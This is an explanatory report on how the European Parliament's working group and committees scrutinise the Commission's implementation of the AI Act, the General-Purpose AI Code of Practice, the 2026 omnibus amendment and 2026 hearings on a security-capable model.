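# How the European Parliament scrutinises the AI Act's implementation and the code of practice for general-purpose AI

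## What the AI Act leaves to the Commission and the code of practice

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages until 2028. Most of its articles concern AI systems, which it regulates according to the risk they pose. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models can perform many different tasks, and companies build them into many products. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no such chapter. The European Parliament and the Council of member-state governments added it, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

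The chapter is short and gives developers little detail on what to do in practice. For that, they look to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the code"). Independent experts wrote the code in 2024 and 2025 in a process run by the Commission, and signing it is voluntary. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) negotiated the Act but had no formal role in the code. Since 2024 they have used a working group, meetings, letters, written questions and an amendment to the Act to scrutinise how the Commission implements it.

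### Parliament, Council and Commission

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and monitors how they are applied. Parliament, which EU citizens elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, decide on each proposal. Both can amend the text, and it becomes law only when they adopt the same version, so they are known as the co-legislators. Parliament's committees do the detailed work. Two of them share responsibility for the AI Act: IMCO, which deals with the internal market and consumer protection, and LIBE, which deals with civil liberties, justice and home affairs. One MEP, the rapporteur, leads the work on a law and negotiates for Parliament. The other political groups name shadow rapporteurs to follow the law for them. Parliament, the Council and the Commission usually agree the final wording in a closed negotiation called a trilogue.

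The 2026 amendment of the AI Act, known as the AI omnibus, went through the whole legislative procedure in about eight months. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, and long trilogue negotiations followed (law firm Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). Parliament voted on its own amendments on 26 March 2026. After the negotiators reached a deal, the Council promised in a letter of 13 May to accept Parliament's position if it matched the deal, and Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Council adopted it on 29 June.

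Trilogues take place behind closed doors, and negotiators leave little public record of why they chose one phrase over another. When a dispute later arises about what a phrase means, the former rapporteurs can speak with some authority about what they intended, but outsiders can't easily check their account.

Once a law is in force, Parliament's role in writing it is over and the Commission takes charge of applying it. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose AI models, as the co-legislators restated in recital 31 of the omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

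The AI Office does this work as part of the Commission, not as a separate agency with a head who answers for it. Article 3 defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission and adds that every reference to the AI Office in the Act means the Commission. So when the AI Office invites companies to sign the code, judges the code or investigates a developer, the Commission is acting, and an MEP who wants to hold someone responsible has to address the Commission. In the omnibus, the co-legislators added a sentence to Article 64 requiring that the AI Office receive adequate resources for enforcement, though "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", which leaves the amount to the annual budget.

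### The duties for general-purpose models

Article 53 puts four duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market. The wording below follows the Act as amended by the omnibus, using the marked-up text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The provider must keep technical documentation on the model, including how it was trained and tested and what its evaluations found, and provide it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must also give companies that want to build the model into their own products the information they need to understand its capabilities and limits. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for recognising when rightsholders have opted their works out of text and data mining. It must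 publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, using the AI Office's template. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the model's parameters and basic information about its architecture and use, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary.

A second layer of duties applies only to models with systemic risk. In the Act, this is a large-scale risk tied to the most capable general-purpose models, though the exact legal definition came into dispute in March 2025. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

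Training compute is a rough proxy for capability, and the Act lets providers rebut the presumption based on it. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that it considers equivalent in capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk. An open-source licence does not exempt a model from these rules.

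Article 55 adds four duties for providers of these models. They must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

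### Why the duties need filling in

Article 55 requires providers to test for systemic risks and reduce them. It does not specify which risks to test for, who should run the tests, how often, or how much remaining risk should prevent a model's release. Engineers acting in good faith could differ by a year's work over what "adequate" and "state of the art" require.

The Act leaves more open in some areas than in others. For technical documentation, its annexes list the minimum contents, which a provider can use as a checklist. Copyright is harder, and *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service, uses it to show how much room the text leaves. Rightsholders wanted strict technical measures on the use of protected works for training, developers wanted to choose their own, and the law was uncertain enough that the code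 could have adopted either approach. Systemic risk is harder still, because the Act gives providers the least guidance there and the companies with the most at stake know the most about the models.

EU product law normally closes such gaps with harmonised standards, which European standardisation bodies draw up at the Commission's request. A company that follows one benefits from a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it complies with the law. No such standard exists for general-purpose models, and the European Parliamentary Research Service reports that the Commission had not requested one as of October 2026. The Commission points providers to the code instead. Under the Act, providers may rely on a code only "until a harmonised standard is published", so the co-legislators clearly saw it as a stopgap, but it has no end date because no standard has been requested.

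The code is also only one of several places where the Act hands a decision on:

| Open point | Who settles it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The 10^25 threshold and other benchmarks for high-impact capabilities | Commission | Delegated act |
| The minimum contents of the documentation | Commission | Delegated act amending the annexes |
| Whether a particular model has systemic risk | Commission | Individual decision |
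| The form of the training-data summary | AI Office | Template |
| How providers can meet Articles 53 and 55 in practice | Independent experts, with the AI Office organising | Code of practice |
| The same, if no adequate code had come about | Commission | Implementing act |

Parliament can block a delegated act but cannot veto an implementing act. It has no formal say over the code of practice, although the code contains the largest share of the substance.

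### Codes of practice under Article 56

Article 56 requires the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" the drawing up of codes of practice. The AI Office and the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, must aim to ensure that a code covers at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The article lists four matters to be covered: how providers keep their documentation current, how detailed the summary of training content should be, what types of systemic risk exist and where they come from, and how providers should assess and manage those risks. The measures for assessing and managing risks must be proportionate to them and take account of their severity and probability.

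The article permits but does not require outside participation. The AI Office "may invite" providers and national authorities, and civil society organisations, industry, academics and other experts "may support the process". The article does not mention Parliament. The co-legislators did set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code. If no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could set common rules itself by implementing act. This gave developers a reason to take part, since they would have had less influence over the Commission's rules.

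Signing the code gives a provider a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) promises signatories less administrative burden and more legal certainty than other providers. The code is voluntary in a limited sense, since a provider that declines it has the same duties under the Act and must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses for sufficiency.

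Signing the code, however, gives providers no presumption of conformity. Under the 2024 Act, the Commission could also approve a code by implementing act, which would have given it "general validity" across the EU. The co-legislators deleted that power in the omnibus. They explain in recital 41 that codes have limited legal effect and grant no presumption of conformity, so formal approval is not strictly necessary, and that providers should be able to rely on a code the Commission has assessed as adequate. Articles 53 and 55 still mention providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, although the approval procedure is gone. The code's standing now depends on the Commission's published assessment that it is adequate and on the duty of the Commission and the Board to keep monitoring whether it works.

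### How the experts drafted the code

The AI Office began the drafting process for the code on 30 July 2024 with a call for participants. The European Commission (2024) invited model providers, companies that build on their models, industry associations, civil society groups, rightsholders' organisations, academics and other independent experts to apply by 25 August. It planned three rounds of drafting and a final text by April 2025. A parallel public consultation drew almost 430 submissions, and nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening plenary on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place* (2024).

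The plenary split into four working groups. For each group, the AI Office selected a chair and vice-chairs from independent experts who had applied, and they drafted the code. In each round they published a draft, discussed it with their working groups, took written comments and wrote the next version. Because the thousand participants disagreed about most things, much of the code depended on what the chairs chose to keep.

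Model providers sat in the plenary like everyone else, but they also had their own workshops with the chairs in each round, the first on 23 October 2024. The Commission's reason was that providers were the code's "main addressees". Member states followed the work through the AI Board. A tentative calendar on the European Commission's web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed four meetings of the Board or its subgroup on general-purpose AI between December 2024 and March 2025. It listed one meeting with Parliament in that period, on 11 December 2024, to which Parliament had invited the AI Office and the chairs. The calendar may not list every contact, but it fits the text of Article 56, which gives the Board a role and Parliament none. The Commission did plan to discuss the template for the training-data summary, which it prepared alongside the code, with both the member states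 and Parliament before adopting it.

The first draft of the code came out on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December. The third, on 11 March 2025, included the lists of risks that led MEPs to protest in writing that month. Participants had until 30 March to comment on it, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), and the chairs planned further meetings after that. The deadline of 2 May passed without a final text.

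According to Marcelin and Apraxine, the code had to spell out a law from the Commission's previous term while the new Commission was trying to simplify rules and catch up with competitors. Several industries asked for a pause in the Act's application. The Commission replied in July 2025 that the legal deadlines would stand, but it was willing to discuss when the code should take effect and suggested the end of 2025.

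The final version of the code appeared on 10 July 2025, almost ten weeks after the deadline and about three weeks before the duties it explains began to apply. The Commission credited the code to 13 independent experts, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. On 1 August it found the code adequate under Article 56, noting that the AI Board would issue its own assessment and that the code remained open to monitoring and adaptation, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The Board also found the code adequate. The AI Office then invited providers to sign and published a list of those that had. Meta, the developer of the Llama models, refused to sign.

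The code contains 40 measures in three chapters:

- The Transparency chapter, for all providers, covers the documentation that they owe to the AI Office and to companies building on their models.
- The Copyright chapter, also for all providers, sets out five measures for the copyright policy, among them a commitment to use web crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists the pages that automated programs should leave alone.
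- The Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and commits them to evaluating and mitigating that risk, protecting the model against theft or unauthorised release, and writing a report on all this before the model reaches the market.

Jones Day's *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds that providers must keep this report up to date after release. A provider whose models pose no systemic risk can sign only the part on Article 53.

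### When the rules apply

The omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and, for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices and toys, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The dates for general-purpose models did not change, as the law firm Goodwin states in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). In the omnibus, the co-legislators amended the provisions on AI systems in Articles 111 and 113, which contain the Act's calendar, but left those on general-purpose models alone.

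The duties in Articles 53 and 55 began to apply on 2 August 2025. For the first year the Commission could not fine providers that ignored them, because the article on such fines did not yet apply. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, a date that the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms after the omnibus. Providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an updated guide from the Future of Privacy Forum, also lists this deadline.

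The grace period applies per model rather than per company. A developer that released one model in early 2025 and another in September 2025 has until August 2027 to bring the older one into compliance. The duties have applied to the newer one since its release, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

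## The Parliament's working group on the AI Act

Since October 2024 a joint working group of IMCO and LIBE has followed how the Commission and the member states apply the AI Act. The idea dates from that summer, before the Act entered into force, when MEPs were already unhappy with the Commission's preparations.

### The complaints of summer 2024

At the time, MEPs objected that the Commission was staffing the new AI Office with little transparency. They were also concerned about civil society's involvement in parts of the implementation, according to a report by the news site Euractiv quoted in the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *European Parliament Sets Up Working Group to Oversee Implementation*.

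In July 2024, Brando Benifei (Italy), a member of the Socialists and Democrats (S&D) and one of Parliament's two rapporteurs on the Act, signed a letter with other MEPs over the worry about civil society. They understood that the Commission planned to start work on the code with only the providers of general-purpose models. They warned that this risked letting the providers "define concrete practices on their own terms", according to the Italian news agency ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024). They expected the code to influence AI governance well beyond Europe, but thought a text shaped by the dominant companies alone would be too narrow to do so. They asked for an "inclusive process" with companies, civil society and academics.

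Less than three weeks later, on 30 July, the AI Office published its open call for participants. ANSA (2024) called this a turning point and reported it together with the MEPs' letter. The MEPs got more or less what they had asked for, and the timing suggests that their letter helped. It is unclear how much the letter changed. The MEPs had complained that the Commission would "initially" involve only providers, so the Commission may have planned to bring in others later, as Article 56 allowed. Providers also kept a privileged place in the open process through their separate workshops.

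### How Parliament set up the group

Parliament decided in late July to set up a working group. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU lawmakers approve working group to monitor AI law's implementation*, reports that it was modelled on two existing groups meant to keep political pressure on the Commission. One follows the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on the responsibilities of online platforms, and the other follows the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits the market power of the largest platforms. Parliament has traditionally had little to do with a law after adopting it, as CADE's *European Parliament forms joint working group to monitor AI Act implementation* notes, but MEPs who work on technology had been pushing for a larger role.

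IMCO and LIBE left the details until after the summer break. *European Parliament's legal committee seeks involvement in AI group* (Kroet) reports that the legal affairs committee (JURI), which is responsible for copyright, had by then asked to join. The committees had already fought over the AI Act when the Commission proposed it in 2021, and had settled that dispute by having IMCO and LIBE lead the work together. JURI got seats in the working group, but IMCO and LIBE kept the chairs.

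LIBE's coordinators, the MEPs who represent each political group in a committee and prepare its decisions, approved the working group on 14 October 2024. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *European Parliament's civil liberty committee clears AI working group* that Sophie Wilmès, a former prime minister of Belgium, was then the favourite to be LIBE's co-chair. The post went instead to Michael McNamara (Ireland), who belongs to the same liberal group, Renew, as Wilmès. IMCO chose Benifei as its co-chair.

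The rapporteurs of the DSA and the DMA had chaired the groups on those laws. Of the AI Act group's co-chairs, only Benifei had been a rapporteur on the Act, and he had spent years negotiating it. LIBE's rapporteur, Dragoș Tudorache, had left Parliament at the 2024 election, when McNamara arrived from the Irish parliament, according to Kroet in *MEPs Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei picked as European Parliament's AI overseers*. McNamara had therefore played no part in negotiating the Act.

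The group first met on 24 October 2024 in Strasbourg, three weeks before the first draft of the code came out. Electron Libre's *Implementation of the IA Act* observed after the meeting that it was unclear how far Parliament wanted to influence the Commission's implementing acts. The group met again on 4 December and scheduled another session for 11 December, the date for which Parliament had invited the AI Office and the chairs.

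### Members, meetings and closed doors

The fullest public description of the group comes from the Belgian parliament, one of whose members attended a meeting with it in April 2026. According to Keuten's *Échange interparlementaire* (2026), the group consists of members of IMCO and LIBE, including some who negotiated the Act, with additional members from JURI, the industry committee (ITRE) and the culture committee (CULT). Kim van Sparrentak (Greens, Netherlands) is one of the former negotiators. She signed Benifei, Artigas and colleagues' *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen, as IMCO's shadow rapporteur for the Greens.

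The group benefits from including negotiators of the Act because trilogues leave few written records. The negotiators remember which wording was a compromise and what each side gave up for it. But they are also judging how others apply a law they wrote, and may be quick to mistake a departure from their intentions for a departure from the text.

The group meets about once a month. McNamara told the national parliamentarians in April 2026 that it had heard from the AI Office, the drafters of the code, and the drafters of a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. It had also heard from data protection authorities, standardisation bodies, companies, civil society and consumer representatives. A typical meeting covers two topics. On 4 February 2026, members discussed the labelling code with its drafters and then the AI omnibus with Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office, according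 to the Parliament's page on the group.

Most of the group's work happens in private. Kroet reported before the first meeting that most discussions would probably be closed to the public, as they are in the DSA and DMA groups. Outsiders can follow the co-chairs' reports to their committees, which Parliament streams and records. McNamara reported to LIBE on the first meeting on 21 November 2024 and took questions from members, according to *Regulamento IA*, Parliament's web page on the group. Parliament links to recordings of nine later reports, from 27 January 2025 to 25 February 2026.

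On 27 January 2025, Benifei told IMCO that the Commission was drafting its guidelines on banned AI practices without transparency. He said that no draft of the latest version was available and that the Commission was paying too little attention to concerns about harm to individuals. He also announced that the group would next meet on 6 and 19 February, according to Stieffatre's *European Parliament's monitoring groups note lack of transparency and resources*. His criticism was public and specific, but listeners had to rely on a co-chair's summary of what the Commission had done.

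Guests occasionally publish what they told the group. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who supervises the EU institutions' own use of personal data and AI systems, put his speech of 4 March 2026 online as *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act* (Wiewiórowski, 2026). The speech does not include the questions that followed or the answers. Officials may speak more frankly behind closed doors, but MEPs then find it harder to hold the Commission to an answer that nobody else heard.

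### The groups for the DSA and the DMA

The older groups work in much the same way but have more enforcement to examine. The DMA group spent its meeting of 13 January 2026 on a single company, Amazon, and asked whether its marketplace and advertising business complied with the law in practice. The DSA group heard Virkkunen on 16 December 2025 about the Commission's enforcement actions. Both examples come from *Subject files*, IMCO's page on its current work.

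For its first 22 months, the AI Act group had no enforcement cases on general-purpose models to examine, because the Commission could not yet enforce those rules. It worked instead on guidelines, codes and the amendment of the Act while the Commission was still making its choices. MEPs are better placed to influence the rules at that stage, but they can examine only the Commission's drafts and promises because it has not yet made decisions. IMCO now uses working groups even earlier in a law's life. It set one up with the trade committee on the ban on products made with forced labour, and that group first met in December 2025, two years before the ban applies.

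### Exchanges with national parliaments

The working group has met twice with members of national parliaments, on 8 December 2025 and 15 April 2026. These meetings dealt mainly with the part of the Act that member states enforce. IMCO describes the first meeting as held in camera, but the Dutch parliament published a detailed report on it, and the Belgian parliament published one on the second, so the public knows more about these two meetings than about most of the group's ordinary ones.

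The December meeting had sessions on the EU's plan for investment in AI, on AI and democracy, and on the application of the Act, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een interparlementaire uitwisseling* (2025). The omnibus, which the Commission had proposed less than three weeks earlier, came up in every session. Several delegations feared that delaying the high-risk rules would create legal uncertainty, especially for small companies, and that the EU was weakening parts of its digital law. Speakers from two governments disagreed with them. Jean Carberry, Ireland's representative on the AI Board, warned of "chaos on day one" if member states did not get more time to build their supervisory bodies. Katinka Clausdatter Worsøe of Denmark's permanent representation in Brussels called the changes technical and denied that they weakened the Act.

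Benifei and McNamara closed the meeting by asking the national parliaments to cooperate on applying the Act and, later, on evaluating it. The plan was to meet once a year, but the second exchange took place only four months after the first.

The meeting's subject was regulatory sandboxes, in which a company can develop and test an AI system under an authority's guidance before putting it on the market. Benifei told the meeting that only eight member states had designated a market surveillance authority as their central contact point for the Act by March 2026, though the deadline was August 2025. According to Keuten, Benifei said Austria and Croatia had designated no authority at all. Benifei asked the national members how far their parliaments had examined their governments' plans, and whether the new authorities had enough money and independence.

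The answers were uneven. A Lithuanian member described a law already in force, with legal support for selected companies that test their systems. An Italian member admitted that parliamentarians sometimes found it hard to see how far their own country had got. Keuten himself, a member of the right-wing Vlaams Belang, said that ministers in Belgium had announced sandboxes but that few existed in practice.

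General-purpose models were a minor topic. A Portuguese member saw the Commission's difficulty in staffing the AI Office as a sign of how few people in Europe know AI policy. Benifei agreed that expertise was short and argued for hiring rules that would let the office compete with private companies for the best people. His position had shifted somewhat from the complaints of 2024, when MEPs questioned how the office chose its staff.

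A French member raised copyright. The French Senate had adopted a bill under which, in certain conditions, courts would presume that an AI provider had used a protected work unless the provider proved otherwise. Benifei took no position on the bill's content but considered it a problem because it would split the EU's rules. He thought the best protection for rightsholders was to apply the AI Act quickly and thoroughly. That approach relies heavily on the code and the training-data summary.

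National parliaments have no authority over the AI Office, but they can question their own ministers, whose officials sit on the AI Board. A Polish member asked for a structured flow of information from the Board to national parliaments. This is still only a suggestion, but it would give parliamentarians access to discussions from which Article 56 leaves out the European Parliament.

### What the group cannot do

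The coordinators of two committees set up the working group, and Parliament describes its purpose as "monitoring and scrutinizing" the Act's implementation and enforcement. The group has no powers of its own and does not vote on legislation. When the Commission proposed the omnibus, the file went to the committees, where McNamara became LIBE's rapporteur and Benifei worked on it for IMCO, according to Agence Europe's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament*. Working groups of this kind also examine delegated acts, but only Parliament as a whole can object to one.

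The group also cannot summon witnesses or demand documents, and its guests attend at the co-chairs' invitation. The EU treaties provide a different body for formal investigations, the temporary committee of inquiry. Parliament may set one up at the request of a quarter of its members to investigate alleged breaches or maladministration in the application of EU law.

In practice the Commission has good reason to accept an invitation from the group, because its members also decide on the Commission's proposals. When Sioli presented the omnibus in February 2026, both co-chairs were working on it in their committees. The group therefore has some leverage when the Commission wants something from Parliament, but less on matters such as the code, where the Commission needed no vote.

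Other MEPs have sought a more permanent body. In *Request for the Establishment of a Standing Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to Parliament's president and the leaders of its political groups, Guzenina, Picierno and colleagues (2026) called for a full committee on AI and robotics to monitor the technology, strengthen parliamentary oversight and coordinate the work of other committees. Most of the letter is about jobs, defence and competition with the United States and China, and it does not mention the existing working group. Its 45 signatories include Wilmès but not Benifei or McNamara.

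Parliament itself has so far asked for less. Its constitutional affairs committee discussed a draft report on AI and the EU institutions with national parliamentarians on 14 April 2026, the day before the working group's exchange, as the European Parliament's *Interparliamentary Committee Meeting on the institutional aspects of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced. The resulting resolution, adopted on 12 November 2026, proposes a "European Parliament AI observatory", according to EUbusiness' *MEPs call for scrutiny of AI impact on democracy* (2026). This would be an administrative unit, set up without extra money, to help committees with tasks such as evaluating AI laws after adoption. It could ease the shortage of expertise that Benifei described in April, but would give MEPs no new right to information from the AI Office.

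## Questioning the AI Office and the authors of the code

MEPs can question the AI Office privately in the working group or publicly in a committee. In an open committee debate, officials answer members directly and journalists can report both sides. MEPs asked most of their questions about the code's drafts in the working group, so outsiders depend on its co-chairs' reports. The public therefore knows roughly what MEPs disliked about the drafts, but little about how the AI Office and the code's chairs answered them.

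### The first draft

The regulatory news service MLex reported in *European Commission to brief EU lawmakers on AI Act’s implementation progress* that the Commission planned to brief members on the Act's implementation at the group's first meeting, on 24 October 2024. The chairs had not yet published a draft of the code. Electron Libre pointed out at the time that Parliament had wanted developers to be open about their training data, and that the scope of this duty depended on texts the Commission was still preparing. MEPs therefore had good reason to ask about those texts early.

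The first draft was out by December, and the session with the AI Office and the chairs was planned for the 11th. The next day, Benifei told IMCO that the group thought some measures needed to be "clarified and strengthened", as Stieffatre reported in *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice*. The group wanted the information providers must share to be good enough to check a model for bias and compliance with data protection law. It found the method for identifying systemic risk unclear. It also asked for the second draft to require providers to have an independent expert assess systemic risks and the measures against them. Without this requirement, a company could test its own model and decide for itself that the remaining risk was acceptable.

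The chairs published the second draft on 19 December, eight days after the session. They had little time to revise it in response to MEPs, and they were also working through the plenary's comments. If a change in the second draft matches a request from the group, the chairs may have made it in response to someone else's comments.

### The second draft

Benifei's complaint of 27 January 2025 about the guidelines on banned practices was urgent because the bans were to apply six days later. Stieffatre reported that companies were also still waiting for guidance on what counts as an "AI system". *AIG Newsletter 24 February 2025* (2025), from the trade body Advertising Information Group, summarised the same report as being about guidelines for general-purpose AI. Those are different guidelines for different companies, so a reader who relied on the newsletter would have misunderstood the complaint.

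Benifei again spoke for the group in IMCO on 17 February, when he gave its verdict on the second draft. According to the Advertising Information Group, he acknowledged one improvement, a more structured classification of systemic risks. The MEPs had asked for a clearer method in December, so the draft moved in the direction they wanted on this point.

Other complaints remained. The draft did not require providers to assess effects on fundamental rights or the environment. Its definition of a serious incident did not fully match the Act's, and a narrower definition could lead a signatory to leave out incidents that the law requires it to report. Benifei also questioned whether the draft was consistent with what the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data protection authorities, requires as proof that a developer processed personal data lawfully. The newsletter's summary does not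 mention the independent expert the group had asked for in December.

Benifei still had "serious concerns" about the transparency of training data and about what "downstream suppliers" could learn about it, according to Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align*. A downstream supplier, such as a small firm that builds recruitment software on a large model, has its own duties under the Act and can't meet them if it knows too little about the model. On 31 January, the AI Office had closed a round of feedback on its template for the training-data summary, so MEPs' criticism came after the participants in the code had commented but before the Commission adopted the final template.

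### The public debate of April 2025

The third draft of the code came out on 11 March, and Parliament posted a recording of a further report to committee on 17 March. Later that month, MEPs who had negotiated the Act wrote to Virkkunen to protest. She spoke to IMCO on 7 April about Europe's potential to lead in AI. MEPs pressed her on age verification and on faster proceedings against online platforms, according to Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 21 April 2025* (2025). The newsletter's summary of the session does not mention the code.

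IMCO took up the code itself three weeks later, on 28 April. The agenda, the European Parliament's *Order of Business* (2025), scheduled a report from the working group and an exchange of views with the Commission. The item was one of eleven in a three-and-a-half-hour meeting and came straight after a discussion of the DMA with Teresa Ribera, another Commission executive vice-president. The agenda does not list the code's chairs, so the Commission had to defend a text that independent experts had written.

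Benifei told the committee that the draft was weakening duties on transparency, copyright and fundamental rights under pressure from industry, as Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 5 May 2025* (2025) reports. He wanted the Commission to revise the code substantially before publishing it, according to Electron Libre. Some of his colleagues warned that too much regulation would hurt European companies, while others wanted stronger protection against discrimination and disinformation. The newsletter does not record the Commission's answer.

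This split probably weakened the criticism. A co-chair who reports on a closed meeting speaks for the group, and the Commission may assume the group speaks for Parliament. But in the open debate, officials could hear that part of IMCO did not share Benifei's concern. They also faced pressure from the opposite direction, as the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to demand that it withdraw the code as "excessively burdensome", according to a Bloomberg story cited in Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*.

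The final text, expected on 2 May, appeared on 10 July. Benifei then said that MEPs had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, but that providers had "obtained important concessions", according to *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. By then MEPs had also sent their letter, and rightsholders and civil society groups had pressed for their own changes, so it is hard to say how much the April debate contributed.

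### From the missed deadline to the omnibus

The group had met six times by 23 April 2025, when LIBE received an update. According to the Advertising Information Group, it had discussed the code, the banned practices and complaints from companies and others that the law was unclear. It planned to discuss "regulatory simplification" at later meetings. Sioli had already indicated in February that the Act would be part of a package of changes to EU digital law, though officials stressed that this would not be a major review. The Commission's proposal in November went further than they had suggested, since it would delay the requirements for high-risk systems.

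The group met again on 30 April, two days before the legal deadline for the code, and on 17 June, about three weeks before the code came out. Both were good times to question the AI Office, because in April it must have known that it would miss the deadline, and in June the chairs were finishing the text. The European Parliament's page on the group links to a recording in which a co-chair reports on both meetings, so this report came at least 48 days after the April meeting. MEPs may have raised useful points in time for the chairs to act on them, but outsiders relying on this recording would have heard those points too late to do much with them before the code was final.

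The page also has recordings of reports from 24 September and 3 December 2025. The September report was the first listed after the code came out and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The December report came two weeks after the Commission proposed the omnibus. Parliament posted the recordings without written summaries, so anyone looking for a particular answer has to watch them. The list also leaves out LIBE's update of 23 April.

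Parliament published somewhat more about the meeting of 4 February 2026 on the labelling code and the omnibus. Article 50 of the Act requires that people be able to recognise AI-generated content, including deepfakes, and companies can use the labelling code to show that they comply. Representatives of the code's two drafting groups presented their progress and discussed it with MEPs. The text was unfinished, so MEPs could still hope to influence it.

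Sioli then gave an overview of the omnibus and joined a discussion with MEPs. Parliament was to vote on its amendments seven weeks later, so MEPs could use what they heard to decide what to change. Parliament's account lists the subjects and speakers but none of the questions or answers.

The next meeting that left a public text was on 4 March. Wiewiórowski published his speech, so outsiders can read what he told members, which they can't do for meetings that left no text. He said his office had written to the EU's institutions before the bans took effect, asking them to stop any banned practice and report back, and that none had reported one. He credited Parliament's help in the budget procedure for some of the staff he had recruited for the new task. He also described a trial sandbox for the EU institutions, set up to test whether his office had the technical skills and staff to run a proper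 one. He promised an answer "in the next months", which anyone can check against the published speech a year later.

### The Mythos hearings of 2026

In spring 2026 IMCO began publicly questioning officials about Claude Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic, the American AI company that developed it, had given access to a limited number of organisations. IMCO held a debate on the cybersecurity risks of such models on 6 May and invited Anthropic, the AI Office and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Anthropic declined, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

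The debate is the best-documented exchange between MEPs and the AI Office, mainly because of Agence Europe's article *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish Social Democrat, asked whether the EU had the money and skills to build its own models for protection. "Are we capable of defending ourselves?" she said. She also wanted the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected products, to apply sooner. Leila Chaibi (The Left, France) thought developers in China or elsewhere might produce open-source models of similar ability within six to twelve months, and doubted that existing rules could deal with them.

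Despina Spanou, a deputy director-general at the Commission, answered that the EU's framework was "designed to be future-proof" and that the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act together would secure these models and the products built on them. But the Cyber Resilience Act applies fully only from December 2027, well after the models Chaibi was worried about might arrive. Agence Europe's account contains no reply to Schaldemose's request to bring that date forward. Spanou conceded that talks on revising the Cybersecurity Act, a separate law, might reveal gaps.

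Sioli told the committee that from 2 August the Commission could demand information and access to models for evaluation, impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover and, in extreme cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. She confirmed that the AI Office had talked to Anthropic but had not obtained access to Mythos. Anthropic had signed the code, and Sioli hoped that it would honour its commitments before any general release. Her answer implied that the AI Office would depend on the company's goodwill for the three months until the Commission's powers took effect.

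Within a week of the debate, news broke that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model with similar abilities. By June, Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos. When Sioli returned to IMCO on 14 July, she cited a new EU action plan on cybersecurity and AI, which she said contained a blueprint for organising access to such models and choosing trusted users. The MEPs' questions may have added to the pressure, but the Commission had itself been pressing for access, and LaCasse attributes OpenAI's offer to competition between the companies.

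The July hearing also showed how little control a committee has over who testifies. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that IMCO had asked for Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, but the company sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. In June the US government had temporarily made Anthropic block foreigners from using its most advanced models, so members had political questions as well as technical ones. Dirk Gotink, a Dutch MEP, took the block as a sign that the transatlantic partnership was less solid than Europeans had assumed.

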